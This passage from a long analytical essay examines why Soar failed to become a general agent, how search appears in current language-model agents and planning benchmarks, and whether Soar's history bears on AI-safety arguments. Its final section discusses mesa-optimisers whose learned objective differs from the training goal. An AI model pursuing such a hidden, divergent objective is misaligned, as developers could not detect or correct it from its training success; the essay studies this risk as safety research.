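Langley defends cognitive architectures, but he finds that they have done little of this kind of reformulation. Dropping unimportant details fits well within existing designs, but reorganising the concepts is harder. He sees a related weakness in how these systems learn categories. A production system typically learns new responses by combining symbols it already has, but a new concept needs a new symbol with its own description. He cites a 2012 refinement of ICARUS that could define new terms, and says the topic needs much more work.

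Forty years after Newell and Simon asked where problem spaces come from, Ohlsson found the question still open. He broke it down into how people perceive the situation, which actions come to mind, where the goal comes from, why they prefer some actions from the start, and how they judge progress. Even judging progress can be difficult. In the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, the obvious measure is the number of people who have crossed the river, but the solution requires bringing two of them back at one point, and smart people get stuck there for minutes.

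The designers could reply that problem spaces had proved very general. Rosenbloom and colleagues point out that researchers had used them to represent tasks from across AI, and that Soar could do simple versions of what two rival approaches did. One Soar program, which designed floor systems for buildings, found a sequence of operators by lookahead, stored it as an explicit plan, and could retrieve that plan to guide its work on a later problem.

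The range of tasks programmed in Soar is good evidence that the problem-space format is general, but a person had to put each task into that format. A hundred programs written for the same architecture don't make one agent that can do a hundred tasks, because each program has its own states and operators, and nothing ensures that they fit together. Recent experiments in which language models write Soar's problem spaces also suggest that the spaces were the missing part, although the experiments have so far used familiar puzzles.

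### Too little learned from the world

Chunking stores what Soar has worked out, so Soar should learn search control easily and have trouble learning anything that has to come from outside. Its designers reported this pattern. Rosenbloom and colleagues placed learning to select operators at the "natural" end of a scale and learning new facts from the environment at the "unnatural" end, even though many other programs could save a fact with a single command.

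Soar was also weak at *induction*, or drawing a general rule from many examples. It had to do this by searching through possible rules, and the researchers had not yet built problem spaces that let it generalise well from varied sets of examples. They also had not tried having it build a model of its environment by experimenting, or sort things into new categories. These gaps look more serious now than in 1991, because language models learn most of what they know from huge collections of examples.

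For decades, the agents had too little general knowledge. In 2017 Chella and colleagues took up a criticism by Antonio Lieto, Christian Lebiere and Alessandro Oltramari, noting that Laird had acknowledged the problem five years earlier and that they could find no published progress since.

Soar later gained a direct memory for facts, a record of events and a way to learn from reward. These additions are a partial test of whether the lack of such mechanisms was the main obstacle. If it was, Soar's agents should have become much more general. They improved, but they still lacked common-sense knowledge when Laird graded Soar in 2022. A large collection of facts such as DBpedia doesn't solve this, because facts about potatoes and ovens aren't operators for cooking. Soar needed to turn experience into new concepts and problem spaces, and none of the added mechanisms did that. Its narrow learning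 therefore largely explains why people had to keep building its problem spaces.

### Symbols without perception

The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to symbolic AI as a whole. Brooks argued that a programmer who gives a system a list of objects has already done the hard part, which is picking those objects out of a messy world. He wanted researchers to start with simple creatures that sense and act. Dreyfus argued that people handle everyday situations through bodily skill and a sense of what matters, and that nobody can write these down as a set of facts and rules.

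Soar fits Brooks's description. Rosenbloom and colleagues acknowledged that their system "does finesse many of the hard issues in perception", including how to identify an object, determine its shape and decide what to attend to. Robo-Soar, an early robot version, had a camera and a mechanical arm. Ordinary software outside Soar turned the camera's signal into the positions, orientations and identifying features of blocks, and Soar then planned how to move them. It could recover when the arm failed to pick up a triangular block and learn to avoid the failure next time, but it never had to detect the blocks itself. TacAir-Soar similarly received information about other aircraft as labelled symbols.

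Langley replies that perception and movement are not central to intelligence. Rats, pigeons and cockroaches are very good at both, he writes, "but they are not intelligent". He may be right that good eyesight isn't intelligence, but this doesn't answer Brooks. Deciding which objects and features of a scene matter means deciding what a state should contain, and programmers had always done that for Soar.

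The missing link to perception doesn't fully explain why Soar stalled, because architectures of its kind also have trouble with some tasks that arrive as words. In an example from Langley, a man who wants a raise tells his boss he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. Most readers immediately recognise this as blackmail. Langley thinks a traditional architecture could represent everything in the story but would have trouble interpreting it, because a rule normally applies only when all its conditions match, and the story leaves most of them unstated. The reader has to fill them in with plausible assumptions, and a camera wouldn't help with that. Early language models also learned to handle such stories from text alone. This counts against the strong claim that a system needs its own senses before it can do much with language, though it leaves open how well such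 a system would act in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build in human knowledge because it helps within the span of a typical project. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a somewhat longer period, methods that use it outperform those that rely on human knowledge. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning as the main methods of this kind.

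Sutton's chess example complicates the view that Soar failed because of search. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Soar was also built around search, which leaves open the question of why cheap computation did not bring it similar success.

The programme stalled partly because most everyday tasks, unlike chess, don't come with a defined problem space. The rules of chess specify every state, every legal move and what counts as winning, so a programmer can write them down completely, and extra computing power directly improves play. For most everyday tasks, someone has to build the space by hand, and a faster computer can search it more thoroughly but can't add what the builder left out.

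Soar also had trouble using parallel hardware. Rosenbloom and colleagues report that a parallel version of its matcher worked on a machine with 2 to 20 large processors but failed on the Connection Machine, which had 16,000 to 64,000 small ones. Running the matcher fully in parallel could require exponential memory, a problem they hoped to fix by restricting what rules could express. They also expected better matchers and faster machines to let Soar hold far more than a few thousand rules. Doorenbos soon showed that they were right about this, though his tests measured speed, not versatility.

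Soar was also limited in the data it could learn from. Chunking learns from problems that Soar solves in a given space, so more computation produces more rules about that space. A language model can train on almost any text, including text about subjects its designers never considered. Soar's designers accepted both chunking and hand-coding as ways to add knowledge, and people wrote thousands of rules for TacAir-Soar, their largest system in practical use. Sutton warns about the short-term gains that come from adding knowledge by hand.

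The bitter lesson explains why Soar fell behind better than it explains why Soar wasn't general to begin with, since neural networks weren't general in 1991 either. Sutton also wrote with hindsight, and there has been no controlled comparison, because nobody has given Soar anything like the computing power used for a modern language model. Still, the lesson has held up better than the opposing view. As late as 2017, Langley wrote that better statistical learning was unlikely to extend what cognitive architectures could do, since people share that kind of learning with rats, pigeons and insects. Language models learn through very many small statistical adjustments, and the breadth of what they can do makes it hard to believe that such learning plays only a minor role in intelligence.

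### A theory that was hard to correct

Some critics thought Soar's main problem was scientific. If the theory was only loosely tied to the program, researchers would respond to a failed experiment by changing the program rather than the theory, and could go on for years without learning that the theory was wrong.

In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, Richard Cooper and Timothy Shallice called Soar an impressive body of research but judged its methodological foundations insecure and the theory "ill specified". They also concluded that it did not hold up as a unified theory of the mind when tested against evidence.

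Some psychologists and philosophers had voiced similar doubts in 1992, in commentaries on Newell's book. Earl Hunt and Duncan Luce titled theirs "SOAR as a world view, not a theory". In *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes compared the problem-space hypothesis to a "particle-space hypothesis" in physics that every physical problem concerns particles. Such a hypothesis would be of very little use to physicists without specific assumptions about how the particles behave.

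Suppes also found Newell's treatment of language very sketchy, although he estimated that researchers had published more than 10,000 articles with data on how people acquire it. He noted that most of the ways Newell had listed in which Soar resembled human thought, such as pursuing goals and being easy to distract, also apply to animals without language. He also thought Soar left too little room for probability, even though perception, planning and action are all full of uncertainty. Rosenbloom and colleagues had themselves listed uncertain knowledge among the things they had no well-developed way to represent.

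Newell's defence of gradual correction drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists can reasonably protect the core of a research programme while changing the assumptions around it. *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programs*, a 2006 case study, found that both Soar and ACT-R had developed in a broadly Lakatosian way. Cooper (2007), in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, described Soar as following these principles only loosely, but argued that an architecture can make scientific progress even if no single experiment could refute it. Soar eventually gained numeric preferences and separate memories, which meant giving up some of the hypotheses of 1987, though the demands of building agents seem to have influenced these changes at least as much as psychological experiments did.

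These criticisms help explain why many psychologists were not convinced by Soar, but they don't explain why it failed to become a general agent. Engineers can see that a program has failed at a task even if the theory behind it is vague. ACT-R's researchers tested it much more closely against human data, and it didn't become general either. Closer testing may even have drawn attention away from the original goal. Ohlsson explains that precise tests of an architecture favour simple tasks that last a few seconds at most and that people already know how to do. He writes that problem solving becomes invisible on that scale.

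### Money, customers and Newell's death

Newell died in 1992, just as Soar was becoming well known outside AI. Soar lost one of its three creators and a leading advocate of a single theory for the whole mind, though Laird and Rosenbloom carried on. His death plausibly slowed the work, but the timing doesn't fit well with it being the main cause. Ohlsson dates the declining influence of Newell and Simon's approach to the late 1980s and early 1990s. He blames practical difficulties as well as theoretical ones, since analysing how one person solved one problem could take 10 to 30 hours. Soar's largest practical system and all its new memories came after 1992.

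The programme did not run out of money either. When Rosenbloom and colleagues first issued their analysis as a report in 1989, they acknowledged support from the US defence research agency DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Sloan Foundation, and military agencies went on funding Soar for decades.

Military funding may have influenced what kind of system Soar became. An air force that commissions simulated pilots wants them to follow known tactics reliably, and writing those tactics as rules is a sensible way to do that. Such work gives researchers little reason to build an agent that can work out an unfamiliar job for itself. But similar limits appeared in ACT-R, which had other leaders and mostly served psychologists, so different customers alone would probably not have prevented them.

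### Separating search from the spaces

The effects of search and of hand-built spaces are hard to separate in Soar's record because Soar always had both. Suppose, though, that the Soar of 1991 could search any space instantly. It would play perfect chess and solve sliding puzzles of any size. But it would still never swing the pliers unless someone had supplied the operator, and if a person asked it in ordinary English to cook dinner, it would have no space to search.

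Now suppose Soar still made only ten decisions a second but received a good problem space for every new task. It would lose to serious chess programs and fail on some large planning problems, as PRODIGY did on most of its deliveries with 50 goals despite having correct operators. But it could handle the checkerboard and many everyday errands. This slow version would be far closer to what Newell wanted than the one with unlimited search. The need for hand-built spaces was therefore probably the main obstacle to generality, and the growth of search was a lesser one.

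If finding a good problem space is itself a search through a vastly larger set of possibilities, the explosion would return at a higher level. That could well happen to any system that tries to invent its representations by comparing them one at a time. Soar's history can't settle the question, because Soar rarely began such a search. It needed operators for changing a representation, and in the few cases where it had them, as in the balance-beam model, people had written those too.

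## Where search appears in current AI agents

A large language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. These tokens are unrelated to the ones Soar's matcher builds. The network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling step picks one. This procedure does not lay out and compare alternative plans, so search has to enter some other way. A program can run the model many times and choose among the results, the model can write out alternatives and reject some before it answers, or the network can look ahead internally while it computes a single token. Under the process reading of the problem-space hypothesis, each of these counts as search only if the system generates candidates and compares them at the moment of decision.

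### Search around the model

*Tree of thoughts*, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, directly revives Newell and Simon's method and cites their work. A language model proposes several next steps for a partial solution and rates how promising each is. An ordinary program keeps the best, drops the rest, and prompts the model to continue from those it kept. In one test, the model had to make 24 out of four numbers, as in (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved 4% of these problems when it wrote out a single line of reasoning and 74% with the tree search. This is run-time search, but a conventional program runs it, and the researchers decided for each task what counted as a step, much as programmers had done for GPS.

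In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1. This method samples possible continuations and explores the high-scoring ones most. Game programs such as Leela Chess Zero successfully combine it with a network that suggests moves and predicts the outcome. Text was harder because it can branch in far more ways at each token than a chess game can at each move. When the team limited the branching, the model tended to get stuck on poor solutions, and they had trouble training a network to score partial reasoning reliably. They got better results from plain reinforcement learning, letting the model write at length and rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. Later reasoning models have also mostly relied on long written reasoning, though one team's failure doesn't show that tree search over text can't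 work.

A simpler approach is to sample several complete answers and take the most common, or have a separate checker pick one. Both methods compare only finished answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared models with and without long written reasoning, giving both the same total number of tokens and counting a problem as solved if any sample was right. On one standard set of mathematics problems, the two did about equally well. Many short attempts can apparently find a right answer about as often as a long one, although someone still has to pick it out.

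Sampling may also help less as models improve. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) reports a random search over the reasoning paths of five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Every model had some paths that were both shorter and more accurate than its usual output, but these were rare, and larger models had less room for improvement. On Newell's graph, that would be a shift from deliberation to stored knowledge. The result is only suggestive for today's leading models, which are far larger.

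Most general agents use a simpler loop, in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) reviews eight general frameworks for running such agents and 42 systems that are more specialised, as they stood in July 2026. The general frameworks supply tools, stored state and ways to pause and resume work. Explicit search appears among the specialised systems. For instance, ADAS and AFlow test different agent designs and keep those that score well, but they do this before the agent starts work. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much sampling commercial products do.

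### Alternatives in the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and much of it reads like search. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of these models, describes them forming new hypotheses, pursuing alternative solutions, and marking turning points with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Ohlsson gave a similar description of how people solve unfamiliar problems.

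Shojaee and colleagues checked whether these alternatives behaved like the candidates in a search. They extracted the intermediate solutions from the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and ran each one through a puzzle simulator. On moderately hard puzzles, the model mostly tried wrong solutions before reaching a correct one late, as it would if it were generating and testing candidates. But on easy puzzles it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones, which a search with a reliable goal test wouldn't do. On the hardest puzzles it often fixed on an early wrong answer and used up the remaining tokens.

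*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) argues that reasoning models wander through possible solutions instead of exploring them systematically. They miss important candidates, propose invalid ones and revisit ones they have already explored. This matters little on small problems but becomes severe on long ones. A model that overlooked the right option at one step in ten and never returned to it would stay on the solution path for ten steps about 35% of the time and for fifty steps about 0.5% of the time. The argument dates from May 2025, so it describes an earlier generation of models.

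Reading a model's written reasoning also may not show which alternatives affected its decision. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's reasoning did not match its final answer.

### Soar's old puzzles as a yardstick

Researchers ran Soar on the Tower of Hanoi, river crossings and the blocks world in the 1980s, and all three are now common tests for language models. Shojaee and colleagues tested models on these and a checker-jumping puzzle because they could increase each puzzle's difficulty gradually and check every move. They took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens.

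"The Illusion of Thinking", a June 2025 paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size on every puzzle it tested. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. In the crossing, three actors and their agents share a boat that holds two, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

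The two failures mean different things. The Tower of Hanoi needs no search once the solver has the standard method, because that method determines every move. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the difficulty is carrying out a long routine without error. A model that made each move correctly 99% of the time would complete seven disks in 28% of attempts, eight in 8% and nine in 0.6%. A constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden collapse. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. They also found that giving the models the algorithm didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble executing it.

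The river crossing does require a little search. With three pairs, six people and a boat can each be on one of two banks, which gives at most 2⁷ = 128 states. A simple program could check them all instantly, so the models' failure at three pairs is better evidence that they did not search systematically. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of larger river crossings in training, which would mean that they were relying on familiarity with the puzzle.

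The study drew quick replies. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the language model Claude Opus, pointed out that river crossings with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, so the study had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), published that July, criticised the same flaw. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, sometimes writing that they would stop to avoid excessive length. When he asked for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. However, he ran only a few trials, and writing such a program is a textbook exercise that a model could recall.

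In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river-crossing puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles but kept their conclusion. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any limit on output length. The objection about impossible crossings also does not explain the failure with three pairs.

Later models do much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi problems alone and 91% inside a framework of cooperating agents. The most careful comparison is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp first posted in November 2025 and have since extended to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and gave conventional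 planning programs 30 minutes for each. The best of these planners, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| Problems solved | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world (45) | 3 | 21 | 34 | 29 |
| Spanner, a repetitive tool-collecting task (45) | 3 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (45) | 0 | 15 | 15 | 22 |
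| Rovers, a resource-management task (45) | 0 | 14 | 16 | 31 |
| All eight domains (360) | 20 | 205 | 245 | 234 |

The models had no tools, so they could not write a search program and run it. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, though it needed much more written reasoning. It often recognised Sokoban and the blocks world from their structure alone. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved almost as many problems as it had with the original names, so remembering the domain can't explain the result.

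This is strong evidence that language models can now plan, but much weaker evidence that they search. In the blocks world, Gemini's reasoning often followed a well-known routine: put every block on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom. That routine provides nearly complete search control. The models were strongest on repetitive tasks, while the conventional planner still did better on Sokoban, where a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These results are consistent with the models relying on good general procedures, though eight domains are too few to be sure.

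*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a similar result from February. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a blocks-world test, taking about 102 seconds on average, while two conventional planners solved 22 and 13 within five minutes. The researchers chose the problems to be hard for such planners. GPT-5.2's time stayed roughly constant as the problems grew, whereas a blind search would have taken increasingly long.

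Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, show in more detail why a blocks problem can defeat a search program and still be easy. In April they tested Gemini 3 Pro on problems where the blocks needed for a new tower start in separate stacks. The bottom block of the new tower is already on the table, under other blocks. Each obstructing block takes two actions to remove, and each needed block after the first takes two more to pick up and place. If *d* is the number of blocks on top of a needed block and *k* is the number of needed blocks, the shortest plan has

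2 × (the sum of all *d*) + 2(*k* − 1)

actions. With three blocks on top of one needed block and two on top of another, that is 2 × 5 + 2 = 12. Anyone who sees this structure can write down the plan, but a general search program faces more and more orderings as the stacks multiply. The planner LAMA ran into trouble at about 25 needed blocks, while Gemini produced shortest plans with more than 100.

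Bohnet and colleagues then put two needed blocks in each stack, so that a planner could no longer treat the stacks separately. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but its plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. A thorough comparison of plans would have found shorter ones. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini had a good strategy for the simple case and fell back on a cruder one for the harder version. Their figures don't entirely agree, since they describe every successful plan in the simple case as optimal but also report that only 21% of those problems were solved optimally. Still, the share solved optimally fell to 10% in the harder version, which supports their reading.

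*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) gives a more pessimistic picture. Of six models, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, and only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable on river crossings. The study seems to have recorded one result per model at each level, so a single error could change the ranking. It also treats a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, but its own formula for the chance of completing a long sequence predicts such a drop on the Tower of Hanoi even for a model that follows the right procedure with occasional errors.

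### Looking ahead inside the network

A network might also search internally, without writing out the steps. Chess is well suited to studying this because researchers can remove the tree search from Leela Chess Zero and examine the network alone, which still plays strongly. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network trains on games in which tree search chose every move. Some of its quick judgement therefore comes from stored results of earlier search, as in a Soar chunk.

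*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) claims that the network does more than this and looks ahead, at least "in certain states". The network has separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. In a method called *activation patching*, the researchers copied the activity for one square from a slightly altered position into the original and measured how much the chosen move changed. Replacing the activity for squares that would matter only for a later move had an unusually large effect. A *probe*, a simple program trained to read information out of a network's activity, identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The researchers selected positions in which the network found a single best line of play, so the figure doesn't apply to chess in general. The network could also represent a good future move without comparing several.

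*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the patching experiments to later moves in the same network. It reports traces of moves up to seven ahead and some evidence that the network considers more than one line, although this varied greatly with the position. These findings come closer to the process reading. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues, from the same network, that learned preferences can override look-ahead, so the network may look ahead and still play the move those preferences favour.

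The evidence from Sokoban is more complete. Researchers trained a small network to play the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that such an agent plans internally, and finds signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the network represents where the boxes will go, revises this plan over time, and acts on it. The agent sometimes moves back and forth before pushing a box, which gives the network time to settle on a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found parts of the network that represent a tendency to move in a given direction, soon or later.

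Extra time also directly improves the network's performance. When researchers showed it the opening position ten times before it moved, it solved 4.7% more levels. A system that only recognised positions would not obviously benefit from the delay. But the gain is modest, and these are small networks trained on a single game. They appear to extend and repair one plan, which is narrower than comparing complete alternatives.

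The evidence is thinner for language models. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began a second line, it represented possible last words, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". This is good evidence that the model planned one line ahead and had more than one candidate available, but it does not show that a model can work through a sequence of actions this way.

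Puzzles can test that ability without examining the network's internals. *Think Fast* (2026), a June study of what models can do without written reasoning, includes 340 Tower of London puzzles, in which a player rearranges coloured balls on pegs. Each puzzle's shortest solution takes one to seven moves, and longer solutions require looking further ahead. A correct answer would show that the network had done the necessary work internally, but experiments like those on chess would still be needed to tell whether it had looked ahead or recognised the answer.

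### What language agents share with Soar and ACT-R

Language agents now have memories, tools and ways to recover from errors, and some of these resemble parts of the old architectures. Fan and Lan compared the old and new systems by asking what triggers each mechanism, what it changes and what the system learns from the result. They found that the developers of modern systems had often arrived at similar mechanisms independently.

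Several agents learn from experience what to store, retrieve or discard, a problem in the area ACT-R covers. In ACT-R, a fact's activation also affects how long it takes to retrieve. No system in the review connected memory, retrieval time and the value of an action in a single rule.

Soar handles diagnosis, recovery and learning as one process, through impasses, subgoals and chunking. Fan and Lan found no language agent that did the same. Other systems do parts of this. PALADIN sorts tool errors into types and looks up a recovery for each, Shepherd can branch from an earlier point in a run and undo changes, and Reflexion stores lessons from failed attempts.

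Soar reaches an impasse when its knowledge doesn't settle a choice, whereas most of the recovery systems respond to an error that has already occurred. A language model's sampling step always picks a next token, so it has no built-in equivalent of a failed decision. If two continuations are equally likely, the step picks one at random. Some agents come closer to Soar's impasses, such as KnowNo, which asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

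The lessons agents store are also less precise than chunks. A note in English may leave out a condition that made the original solution work, and its meaning depends on how the model interprets it later. The rules that CogRec, the Soar-based recommender, takes from a language model's answers may also leave out such conditions.

One person assigned the review's ratings, which Fan and Lan call provisional, and a wider search might find systems they missed. They first listed six missing combinations but removed one after finding that a system called GraSP already chose, checked and repaired learned skills as a single process. They propose adding typed impasses, protected subgoals and learned recovery rules to an existing agent, but do not claim that copying Soar would make agents better. They would count the idea as a failure if the agent kept repeating the same mistakes.

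## Whether the history counts against search-centred pictures of advanced AI

Some influential work in AI safety assumes that an advanced AI will decide what to do by searching through possible plans and picking the one that best serves its goal. On this *search-centred picture*, most of the system's competence comes from run-time search. Soar was a long and serious attempt to build a general agent of roughly this kind, so its record might be evidence for or against the picture.

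### Search as the mark of an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal workings, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

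Training is a search through the possible settings of a network's parameters. It often produces a network that does no searching, such as an image classifier. But it might produce one that runs its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimiser*. They worry that its objective could differ from the one its developers used in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may be looking for doors or for red things, and its developers can't tell which from its success in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent looking for red things would navigate skilfully to one of those objects instead of a door.

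In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger calls this definition "very mechanistic". He mentions another approach, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a thing as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, whatever is happening inside it.

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that training may well produce a different kind of search from the one many people imagine. They picture "babble and prune", his term for making up complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. This is usually very inefficient, so they conclude that training won't favour it. Wentworth points out that people planning a trip to the grocery store may never compare two complete plans. Someone with a full calendar looks for a free hour first, because time is scarce and shops are everywhere. They then choose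 a shop near wherever they will be, remember that frozen food has to go straight home, and move the trip to the end of the day.

Wentworth defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Such a process is *retargetable*, meaning that if it is given a different goal, it returns a plan for that goal instead. It can also call itself on smaller problems, as when a program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle first looks for one to Sacramento.

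Efficient search needs rules of thumb. These are usually specialised, which seems to count against a general search process, but Wentworth argues that a system can generate them as needed. In *problem relaxation*, it ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the answer as a guide to the real one. In a maze without walls, for example, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit gives a rough idea of which way to try in the real maze. Many rules of thumb also depend more on a person's surroundings than on the goal. Looking for a free hour first helps a busy person plan a workout, a cinema trip or a shopping trip.

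This definition is broader than the process reading of the problem-space hypothesis, which requires a system to generate and compare candidates. One reader objected that the definition seems to cover a standard formula for fitting a line to data, which can be applied to a wide range of problems and gives the best answer without comparing candidates.

### Services and shards

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that a superintelligent AI would resemble a single mind pursuing a goal. He focuses instead on the services AI systems provide by performing tasks, such as translating documents. He expects these services to spread until they cover nearly every task, including the development of new services. General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection of services. Agents would be one class of product within it, and progress would not depend on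 them.

*AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task within set limits on its results, resources and time. The entry contrasts this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited period.

An AI service can still use search. Drexler uses engineering design as an example of planning and argues that it divides into subtasks that don't resemble an agent's work. He also argues that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that seeks reward, and acknowledges that a world of AI services would bring "ample risks" of its own.

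*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The report had suggested that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. In his own update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler keeps the services model and applies it to language models.

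Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory* questions the idea of a single goal. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Pope and Turner think reinforcement creates human values, which influence decisions when particular contexts activate them. They call these influences *shards*. When someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. Similar thoughts then have more influence on similar occasions.

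If training shapes AI systems in the same way, an advanced system might have many such influences and no single objective that ranks all its plans. The theory allows for planning, since a shard can use the system's planning ability to bring about what it favours. Drexler, Pope and Turner can therefore accept that advanced AI will search. They mainly dispute that one goal will govern the whole system.

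### The argument from Soar

An argument from Soar's history against the search-centred picture would need four premises:

1. Soar was a fair test of run-time search as the basis of general intelligence.
2. Soar failed to become generally intelligent.
3. Its reliance on search was the reason.
4. A design that fails when people build it is unlikely to arise through training.

If all four are true, training probably won't produce an advanced AI whose competence rests on run-time search.

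Soar seems to have failed by its own standard. Laird wrote in 2022 that Soar was meant to support agents whose capabilities "approach those found in humans", and its agents remain far from that. Its developers could reply that the work isn't finished, but the argument relies only on the fact that a long and capable effort fell well short, not on proof that Soar could never succeed.

It is less clear whether Soar was a fair test. Its designers set out to build a general intelligence, and Rosenbloom and colleagues counted real-time interaction with the outside world among the abilities it would need. Soar could also apply search to any decision.

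Soar was not limited to babble and prune either. By 1987, Newell and colleagues had also obtained A\*, a path-finding method that Wentworth uses to show that search need not compare complete plans, and constraint propagation, which repeatedly uses a problem's constraints to narrow the possible values of its variables. Their list also included "simple abstraction planning", which is close to problem relaxation because Soar solves a simplified version of a problem and transfers the solution to the original.

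Soar had used abstraction planning on only one task, and its researchers were still looking for a general form of the method. It therefore lacked the general source of rules of thumb that Wentworth thinks makes broad search practical. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the best programs for Go, chess and shogi in 2019 combined tree search with learned rules of thumb. Early Soar had no comparable way to learn which states were promising, because chunking preserved whatever scoring rule a programmer had supplied.

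Judging a whole approach by an early failure is unreliable, since the same reasoning would have ruled out neural networks in 1991. Soar was a reasonable test of search in hand-built problem spaces on the computers of its time, but it is much weaker evidence about search combined with a large store of learned knowledge.

### Whether search was to blame

The premise that search caused the failure is the weakest of the four, because the need to build problem spaces by hand was probably a greater obstacle. A defender of the premise could reply that Soar's designers had to build these spaces because they based everything on search. A system has to know the possible states and operators before it can search among them, whereas one that imitates good examples can act without an explicit list of either.

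This reply is partly right, but it shows only that search needs something else to supply the problem space. Wentworth similarly treats gathering information, building models of the world and carrying out plans as separate parts of problem solving, with search covering only the planning. A system with an excellent planner but no way to learn what its actions do would fail much as Soar did.

Soar's problem spaces don't have to come from a programmer. Language models have started to write them, though so far mostly for familiar puzzles. ACT-R, which relies on retrieval, also needed human preparation. Soar's record is therefore poor evidence that search would hold back a system that had learned a good model of the world.

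### Whether training finds what designers could not build

Programmers never managed to write rules that reliably distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, but trained networks do it easily. The failure to build something by hand is therefore weak evidence that training can't produce it. Small networks trained on Sokoban also appear to have learned to plan, although nobody built a planner into them.

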